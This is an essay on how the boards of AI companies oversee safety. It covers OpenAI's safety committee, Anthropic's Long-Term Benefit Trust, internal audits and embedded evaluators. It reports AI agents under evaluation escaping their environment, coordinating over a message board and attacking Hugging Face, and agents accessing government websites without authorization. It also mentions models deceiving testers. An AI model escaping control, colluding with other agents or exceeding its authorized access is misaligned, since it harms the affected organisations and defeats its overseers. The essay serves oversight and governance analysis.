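The structure faced its hardest test in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents had been communicating through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop it. Not For Private Gain describes the sequence, mostly from OpenAI's own reports:

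| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | Agents begin exchanging messages; a team notices that month but doesn't see the significance |
| June 27 | Staff link suspicious activity to the evaluation but advise that they need not stop it |
| July 4 | Agents crash an internal server, which OpenAI then repairs |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the cyber evaluations |
| July 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face |
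| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

The software that OpenAI uses to monitor its models' reasoning was not running on these evaluations.

Nothing public shows whether the committee knew about any of this before the attack. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation. The committee was responsible for "model development" as well as releases, so it could have required monitoring during tests. But its best-known power is to halt a release, and these models caused the damage before anyone had to decide whether to release them.

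Kolter's right to information also has a gap. He receives what the company's directors receive, plus any further safety information they get. If managers think an incident is too minor to report to the company's board, the agreements don't require them to tell him about it. Employees may tell him anyway, and the committee may have its own arrangements for hearing from them, but the agreements don't mention any.

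The committee may also lack people to look for problems. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation has staff dedicated to overseeing the company, though it has hired people to make grants. In the bank studies, having strong, well-placed risk staff seemed to matter more than having more independent directors.

After the attack, OpenAI slowed down several times. In August it temporarily held back some training of its newest models. In late September it paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorization. Days later it shelved the release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized scope.

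It isn't clear what part the committee played in these decisions. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, attributes the delay to concerns that OpenAI's researchers raised, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes only Jain's explanation. Neither mentions the committee. Managers may have held the model back without regard to the committee, or because they expected it to reject the model. A veto can influence managers even if the committee never uses it, but outsiders then can't tell whether the committee is strong or idle.

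Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, defended the agreements when she announced them, saying OpenAI had committed to a structure that puts safety and security first. Her office and California's can question OpenAI's leaders in regular private meetings, so they may know much more than the public does. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that outsiders struggle to judge how well a company is run because it can keep most of the relevant information private.

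OpenAI's first annual report on its mission is due around late October 2026. Not For Private Gain wants the report to explain when the committee has used its powers, whether managers told the committee about the earlier escapes, and what staff and money the committee has. The agreements require the report to show progress toward the mission but don't require it to answer any of those questions.

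## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts that in the days after OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, Anthropic's investors and customers kept asking its general counsel whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it could not. Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI, and they too wanted people without a financial stake to have a say over their company, but they gave those people less direct power. The five members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of Anthropic's directors, but they can't vote on the board's decisions or dismiss the chief executive.

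### How the trust works

Anthropic announced the trust in 2023 and called it an experiment. The company's reasoning started from externalities, the costs and benefits that fall on people outside a deal. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company, but the public can't, and Anthropic expected AI to affect the public more than almost any other technology. It was already a public benefit corporation, so its directors were allowed to weigh the public's interests against the stockholders'. But only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and Anthropic thought this permission would achieve little if nobody could hold directors to account for ignoring the public's interests.

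Its solution was to create a stockholder with no interest in money:

1. Anthropic's charter provides for a special class of stock, Class T, which carries the right to elect some of the directors and remove them.
2. A trust holds all of this stock. Most trusts manage property for beneficiaries, such as someone's children. This one is a purpose trust, which has no beneficiaries and must use its powers for a stated goal. Its goal is the same as the company's, to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".
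3. Five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic decide how the trust uses its stock.
4. The directors they elect join the others on the board, which hires the chief executive and oversees the company.

The trustees also receive advance notice of certain actions. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous reading of the charter, these include handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the shares.

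The trust's power grew in stages, depending on both the date and how much money Anthropic had raised. It began with one of five board seats, and Anthropic promised it a majority within four years. By October 2026 it had the right to fill four of seven seats. Anthropic phased in the trust's power because it wanted time to correct mistakes in the design and believed that young companies work best with few people to consult.

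Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, as hospital boards do, although they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. Trustees serve one-year terms. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who helped Anthropic design the trust, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the short terms make the trustees regularly reconsider each other's membership.

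Neither the lawyers nor the company's announcement mentions what the trustees are paid. A fixed fee wouldn't rise with the share price, but a trustee who relied on it might hesitate to annoy the colleagues who re-elect her each year. Mutual fund directors similarly have a reason to stay on good terms with the fund's adviser.

The rule against financial interests covers the trustees, but neither account applies it to the directors they elect. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists the founders' shares from the company's prospectus, but not those of the directors the trust elects. If Anthropic pays these directors partly in stock, as large companies usually do, they would have much the same financial interest in a launch as the independent director in the earlier example, who voted yes at a 1% risk of disaster. Unlike the trustee in that example, who could vote no, Anthropic's trustees can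 only elect the directors who vote.

### Shares and seats after the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The company had raised $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. For the listing it adopted five classes of stock, which Financial Express and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describe:

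| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of votes on general matters | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
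| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires | Generally converts into Class A when an unrelated buyer acquires it |

Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that each of the seven founders has one vote in Founder LLC, so any four can decide how it votes. The founders also own Class A shares, which puts their total share of the votes above 50.1%. When the plan first emerged, CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO* reported that this control would last as long as three of the founders kept a minimum number of shares.

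In practice, then, the trust chooses four directors and the founders choose three. In October 2026, before the listing, the board looked like this:

| Seats | Who elected them before the listing | Who elects them now | Directors in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The trust | The trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy |
| 2 | Common stockholders | Stockholders, with the founders holding 50.1% | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
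| 1 | Preferred stockholders, mainly investors | Stockholders, with the founders holding 50.1% | Yasmin Razavi |

The vacancy had been open since Jay Kreps resigned in May. It left the board with three directors elected by the trust and three who were not, and under the charter then in force the chief executive normally broke ties. For at least five months, the trust was entitled to a majority but didn't have one. Only the trustees could fill the seat, and loops thought they should do it faster.

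Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because a single holder, the trust, can elect most of its board (UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*). Such companies are exempt from some of the exchange's independence rules. Anthropic keeps its audit and pay committees fully independent, but it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the nominations and governance committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust is meant to be independent of management, but its power to elect most of the board is what allows a manager to help nominate directors. Shivdasani and Yermack found that companies appointed fewer independent directors when the chief executive sat on the nominating committee. The harm may be smaller here because the trustees make the final decision on four of the seats.

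The board also has a safety and risk committee. According to the October filing, its members were Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official. The trust appointed both. Narasimhan knows how a company decides whether a product is safe enough to sell, but neither man has a background in AI research.

The committee's powers are less clear. OpenAI's safety committee has written authority to halt a release. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit mandate giving Anthropic's board the final say on whether to release a dangerous model.

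### Who can overrule the trust

Accounts differ on who can end the trust, partly because the rules are spread across several documents and partly because they changed with the listing.

In 2023 Morley and colleagues described three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this last route a failsafe in case it had designed the trust badly. The required supermajority would grow as the trust gained power, but neither account gives a percentage.

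The widely discussed 2024 post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* focused on the failsafe. It argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic had recently raised $7 billion, mostly from Amazon and Google, so readers could easily imagine that these two companies, which had a strong interest in faster launches, held much of that power.

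Then in October 2026 loops read the charter and found no such override. The charter required both the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes to convert the Class T stock into ordinary shares. The two findings are compatible because the charter protected the stock, while a still-secret agreement probably let stockholders rewrite or dissolve the trust that held it. loops presumed that the failsafe was in that agreement.

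The listing changed who could use this power. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees' Class E shares, which carry a vote on a few matters, probably play a part. Business partners' Class N shares have no ordinary vote, and public investors can't outvote the founders. The fear in 2024 was that outside investors would abolish the trust to protect their profits, but the managers and staff it is meant to check are now best placed to do so.

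How easily they could do it depends on the threshold. Suppose that overruling the trust took a fixed share of the general votes, and that the founders' 50.1% counted towards it. They would need this much support from the Class A shares:

| Share of votes required | Class A votes the founders would need |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 33% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 85% | 70% |

Scattered investors would struggle to reach the threshold, but it is much easier for a group that starts with half the votes. If each class has to approve separately, the founders' block matters less and the employees' vote more. Stokel-Walker describes any change to the structure as very difficult because it needs substantial agreement from several parties. But founders and employees would probably agree in the situation that worries critics, when the trust's directors try to remove a popular chief executive. OpenAI's staff had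 to threaten to resign to reverse their board's decision, whereas Anthropic's staff, on Mowshowitz's reading, could help vote the overseers out.

The Standard reports that Anthropic's directors would have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose even if the trust's stock passed to a holder not bound by the mission. This requirement limits the damage such a transfer could do.

The failsafe also has defenders. Fortune (2026) describes a paper arguing that Anthropic's structure is better than OpenAI's, though neither has resolved the tension between mission and profit. The main difference identified in the paper is that a supermajority of investors can terminate Anthropic's trust. Investors may be more willing to fund a company with such a trust if they can end it when it is badly run. Without a failsafe, nobody could stop five trustees who choose their own successors from becoming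 incompetent or pursuing a cause of their own. But investors or founders could also use this power to abolish a trust that is doing its job at their expense.

### A power to choose directors

In 2023, an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap for its article *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee, even after it had appointed most of the board. The trust does lack that direct power, but the trustees could replace their four directors with four who agreed with them, and the new majority could then dismiss the chief executive.

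This would be slow, because the trustees would have to learn of the problem, agree on it and find four qualified people willing to join the board during a crisis. A company can release a model in much less time. The trust is therefore poorly suited to stopping a particular launch, and Anthropic said from the start that it did not expect the trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions. It expected them to focus on rare, extreme risks, for example by making sure the company's leaders had reasons to test future models carefully instead of rushing to be first.

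For that purpose, choosing directors may work better than a veto. A director who knows the trustees picked her and can drop her has a reason to ask about safety at every meeting. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that stability was a key aim. She still thought a crisis like OpenAI's could happen at Anthropic.

The design might also help the trustees learn more. In Adams and Ferreira's model, executives hide information from a board that is likely to overrule them. Anthropic's trustees advise the company's leaders on major decisions (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). They can't overrule anyone directly, so managers have less to lose by being frank with them. The advantage would disappear if managers expected the trustees to replace directors because of what they learned.

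### Who the trustees are and what they can see

Anthropic said in 2023 that its trustees would have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In October 2026, according to Kahn, there were four, with one seat vacant:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security
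- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who advises the US government on defense and technology as a member of a group of scientists called JASON

None of these trustees is a specialist in AI safety. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, is one, but he left in April 2024 to work at the US government's AI Safety Institute (*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*). He now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Stubbs can follow technical evidence and uses AI in his research. But Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body, not an AI safety body, and the trustees' backgrounds support his view.

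This may be less of a weakness than it sounds, since the evidence on whether experts make bank boards more careful is mixed. The trustees' main task is to choose directors, and people who have run large institutions may be good at that. They would need more technical help to tell whether those directors were asking the right questions.

Under their agreement with Anthropic, the trustees can request any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect confidential customer information or when a request would clearly cost much more than it was worth. These exceptions seem reasonable, though Anthropic is presumably the first to judge whether one applies.

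But the trustees' right to ask helps only if they know what to ask for, as the Wells Fargo case showed. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the lawyers' account mentions staff who work only for the trustees. The right to "resources" might cover hiring some, which would be a cheap way to strengthen the trust.

### The trustees' motives

The design's main attraction is that a trustee with no shares has little to lose by objecting. But the ban on financial interests doesn't cover what a trustee might earn from the company later. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined the trust. In August he left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

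There is no sign that the prospect of a job influenced anything Cuéllar did as a trustee, and he may not have thought of it until late. But his move showed other trustees that the company can hire the people who oversee it. Some departures reflect better on the trust. Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a research organization, stepped down in December 2023 to avoid potential conflicts with RAND's policy work. Of the first five trustees, only Shah remained by October 2026. High turnover prevents cozy relationships, but it also leaves most trustees still learning how the company works.

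Morley and colleagues write that the company can sue to enforce the trust's terms, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. They mention nobody who could sue on behalf of the public. Those who can sue are more likely to complain that the trustees were too strict than that they were too lenient. The legal risk to the trustees is probably small, though, because a plaintiff would still have to show that they had broken the trust's terms.

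So the trust depends heavily on its members' sense of duty. Frazier called the arrangement one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments he had seen, and also "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He noted that the founders had helped select the first trustees, which could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. The research on co-option suggests that the doubt is warranted, but co-opted directors owe their seats to an executive more directly than today's trustees do, since other trustees elected today's trustees.

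### How far the purpose reaches

Anthropic's directors do not have the duty that made DuPont's pollution look sensible. They must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its public purpose. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Twitter, whose directors could hardly refuse Elon Musk's very high offer, whatever they thought of him as an owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations.

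OpenAI's rule is stricter in one respect, because its directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests when they decide on safety. Anthropic's directors may, and no rule sets how much weight each interest should get. In the trillion-dollar launch example, the expected gain to stockholders was $0.89 billion and the expected loss to everyone else was $10 billion. A director who balanced the two would refuse the launch even if she gave a dollar of harm to outsiders only 9% of the weight of a dollar for stockholders.

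The harder problem is that the public might also benefit. Suppose the director believed that success would bring outsiders medical advances worth $20 billion. She would approve the launch even if she gave outsiders' interests full weight, because the expected benefit of $19.8 billion would exceed the expected harm. Nobody can check that estimate beforehand, and people who work at an AI company tend to be optimistic about what AI can do. A purpose as broad as the long-term benefit of humanity can support either a delay or a faster launch.

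Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Boston 25 News that the real test would come if the public benefit became costly. Anthropic warned investors in its filing that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests (The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*). Such a warning protects the company from lawsuits but doesn't commit it to any such decision. In the recorded discussion *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), Frazier and Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor who studies unequal voting rights, discussed what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit.

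### What the trust has visibly done

The trust's clearest public acts are electing trustees and directors, though even these aren't always easy to see. When Anthropic announced that Liddell had joined the board, it didn't mention who had elected him, and loops worked out by elimination that it was the trust.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards, the kind of long-range decision that the trust exists to watch. Critics were still citing the change in November, when the Center for AI Safety published a statement accusing Anthropic of retreating from its promises. The signatories included the economist and Nobel laureate Oliver Hart. Mint's account of the dispute doesn't mention the trust, or whether the trustees supported, opposed or had any part in the change. Kreps, the director who resigned in May, had held one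 of the trust's seats, but loops presumes that he left because of a conflict of interest.

There is no clear public evidence that the trustees influenced Anthropic's decisions to pause some of its training in 2026. This doesn't show that they had no influence, because trustees who gave good advice in private and chose careful directors would leave few traces, as would trustees who did nothing. In October loops noted that the trust doesn't have to make any public filings, and urged Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement, which might oblige the trust to elect particular directors.

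## Rules and proposals to inform and strengthen AI company boards

The other large American AI developers have ordinary company boards, and at most of them one or two people can outvote all other shareholders. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, sit on the board of its parent company, Alphabet, and together hold most of the shareholder votes. Mark Zuckerberg chairs Meta's board and holds most of its shareholder votes. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which has merged with his AI company, xAI. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, though its chief executive, Satya Nadella, also chairs its board.

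The other directors are mostly business executives and investors, with a few academics. A Microsoft board committee on social and public policy covers responsible AI, while Alphabet and Meta give their audit committees broad responsibility for risk. In September 2026 Google, Meta and xAI, but not Microsoft, signed an accord with the White House in which each company promised to have an independent board committee oversee its AI controls.

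A founder with most of the votes can replace the members of such a committee. At Google, Meta and SpaceX, better information would therefore do more to help directors persuade the founder than to help them overrule him. It could also make it harder for a founder who heard about a danger in front of independent directors to claim later that he didn't know.

### Staff and auditors who work for the board

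The simplest proposal is to give directors a small staff of their own. A safety committee might hire two engineers and a lawyer to read test results before a release and tell the directors what to ask. Only the committee could dismiss them. American law already lets the audit committees of listed companies hire advisers at the company's expense. Neither the OpenAI Foundation nor Anthropic's trust is publicly known to have its own staff for overseeing safety.

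In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested the claim. A board committee with its own staff could have counted such incidents.

A more developed proposal is an internal audit team, which checks how well a company manages its risks and reports to the board. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describes a model that divides this work among three groups. The people who build and sell the product manage its risks, specialists in areas such as compliance help and challenge them, and internal auditors are independent of both. For example, a chief risk officer might tell the board that a model has passed its biological weapons tests. The head of internal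 audit would tell the board how far to trust that report, and might point out that the people who built the model also ran the tests.

Schuett lists other ways test results could mislead a board. Staff may not have tested for a dangerous ability at all, laboratory results may not hold in the real world, and a model might one day deceive its testers. Auditors could also check whether the company follows its own safety policy, since a promise to pause when safeguards are inadequate gives everyone involved a strong reason to judge them adequate.

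Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare what the auditors could examine. The ratings are their judgments, not measurements:

| Subject of the audit | Example question | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Do the tests for dangerous abilities work? | Quickly | High |
| The systems around it | Would monitoring catch an agent that misbehaves? | Less quickly | Medium |
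| Governance | Does a failed test reach the board? | Slowly | Low |

Governance audits cost the least and are the most useful to directors who worry that information isn't reaching them. But it would have taken a systems audit to find that OpenAI's monitoring wasn't running on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack.

Schuett found no sign that any leading AI developer had an internal audit team when he wrote. Such teams are standard at listed companies, but they have traditionally focused on finance, so a company can have one and still lack anyone auditing AI safety.

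### A direct line from safety researchers

A researcher who thinks a model is dangerous may fear losing her job if she says so. Schuett suggests that she could go to the internal auditors, who don't answer to her managers and could take the matter to the board. Because the auditors work for the company, she wouldn't have to disclose sensitive details to outsiders. He acknowledges that internal auditors don't typically handle such reports.

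California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires the largest AI developers to give employees who work on serious safety risks an anonymous way to report them. The company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person.

A quarter can be too long to wait. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to its evaluation two weeks before the agents attacked Hugging Face. In urgent cases, a researcher would need to be able to call the committee's chair.

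### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, with much the same access as employees, to check whether they follow their stated safety practices (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). He committed Anthropic to this, and Altman replied, "we will do the same" (Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*).

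Anthropic began in October with six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ considerably:

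| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk staff, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Agreed models, claims and periods; employees whom OpenAI selects | A handful of models and selected evaluations |
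| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question | Independent conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence published | Transluce controls the report, but OpenAI can request redactions and bar results on internal-only models |

Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but concludes that they don't meet Altman's pledge. Still, UA.News reports in *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* that OpenAI agreed not to withhold information from Apollo merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that Apollo can publicly explain the limits of its work.

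The most important term for boards is in Transluce's agreement, which gives the foundation's Safety and Security Committee the complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes about access directly to the committee. The committee will therefore get information that doesn't pass through managers, but only about how well OpenAI tests its models for problems such as deception. CNA's account of METR's terms at Anthropic doesn't mention any report to the board or the trust, although the White House accord, which Anthropic also signed, calls for one.

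### The White House accord and audit laws

President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its text, in which each company promises to:

1. Monitor its models during training and use, and make sure they don't hack into systems.
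2. Give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check it too.
4. Designate an independent committee of the board to oversee these teams, receive the auditors' and evaluators' reports, and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

The second promise resembles Schuett's proposal, and the fourth gives directors a specific job, as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did with audit committees. But the accord is voluntary, and according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it neither establishes a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. Meta could also comply by using a committee of formally independent directors who all depend on Zuckerberg for their seats.

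The government may add to the accord. A new federal Super Intelligence Force, announced on October 4, is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

Illinois's Senate Bill 315 provides for annual audits of large AI developers from 2028. Annual audits suit slow-changing matters, such as who reports to the board, better than they suit models. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so about three could come out between audits.

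Many developers have signed Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It requires a company to make someone responsible for assessing how well it manages the most serious risks, and to report the results to its board or an equivalent body. The company can choose insiders or outsiders to do the assessment.

These rules mostly set requirements for companies, and they don't make individual directors liable for a bad decision. Amodei's proposals for a law don't appear to make directors liable either. The five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and the pace of development, and none is specifically about boards.

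Delaware's duty of oversight could help, because a director who has received an auditor's written warning can't claim she didn't know. But the duty requires little of a board that knowingly accepts a danger, as long as no law is broken. A stronger law could set requirements for AI safety committees like those the Federal Reserve sets for large banks' risk committees.

### Cost, payment, leaks and expertise

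These measures take time and money. Schuett thinks an internal audit could have delayed OpenAI's GPT-4 by weeks or months, on top of the six months the company spent on safety work. He argues that rushing is also expensive, citing the $100 billion in market value Alphabet lost after its chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. That loss gives shareholders a reason to avoid embarrassing launches, but it is a weaker argument for caution when a launch would probably go well and the main danger is to other people.

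Others worry that there is too little checking. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Suppose a company has 200 safety controls and five are broken. Evaluators who check 20 at random have a 41% chance of finding at least one broken control. Checking 100 would raise the chance to 97%. A small team can do better by starting with the controls that matter most, but a board shouldn't take a clean report from it as proof of safety.

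Auditors also depend on the companies they audit, as Arthur Andersen did on Enron. METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, and Transluce isn't accepting any for its pilot. Donors seem willing to fund such work, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But the companies still choose their evaluators and provide the access those evaluators need, so an evaluator who is too critical may not be invited back.

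In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a law that would require developers to hire evaluators with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from picking the most lenient one (The Decoder). Until such a law passes, a board's safety committee could choose the evaluator itself, as audit committees choose accountants. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors and sees a giant loophole in the accord. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it could gain from stricter rules on who may do this work.

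Companies fear, with reason, that evaluators will leak their secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, although it believes that nobody accessed sensitive information. Anthropic withholds its model architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. These risks are reasons to control access and redact public reports, but not good reasons to redact what directors see, since directors already have a duty to keep the company's secrets.

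Few people understand both auditing and advanced AI. Schuett suggests training auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), in a critique of a regulatory plan from OpenAI, warned that most of what the plan needed, including institutions to carry out assessments, did not yet exist. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the FRONTIER Act, a proposed American law, would create the missing profession by attracting engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. That seems plausible, but the profession would have little experience when the first audits took place.

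### Boards that collect reports without acting

The most serious objection is that directors may treat even excellent reports as paperwork, as Silicon Valley Bank's board often did. Managers can also gain informal influence over internal auditors, which Schuett calls an ongoing problem for every audit team, so the reports may become less critical over time.

The accord's promise to fix problems addresses this only if someone checks that it is kept. A company could go further and bar a release while a serious finding remains open, unless the committee's members sign a statement accepting the risk and explaining why. If the committee were too busy or uncertain to act, the launch would then be delayed by default. The rule would fail if managers could decide which findings count as serious.

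The evidence from banks and hospitals supports some of these measures better than others:

| Measure | Closest evidence | How much support it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Board staff and a direct line to the board | Banks with stronger risk staff had smaller losses in 2008, and so did the few whose risk officer reported to the board | Some, though careful banks may simply do both |
| A board committee on AI risk | Bank risk committees seemed to help only if they met often; hospital boards that paid more attention to quality tended to have better care | Some, for a committee that meets often |
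| Internal audit of AI safety | Studies of other organizations link internal audit to stronger controls and less fraud | Indirect |
| Evaluators inside the company | Bank examiners, who have legal powers | Argument alone |
| Annual outside audits | Financial audits, which didn't prevent Enron | Argument alone |
| Legal duties on directors | Directors rarely pay damages themselves | Argument alone |

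Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. METR can only publish its findings, whereas examiners can order a bank to change, though even that power didn't prevent Silicon Valley Bank from failing.
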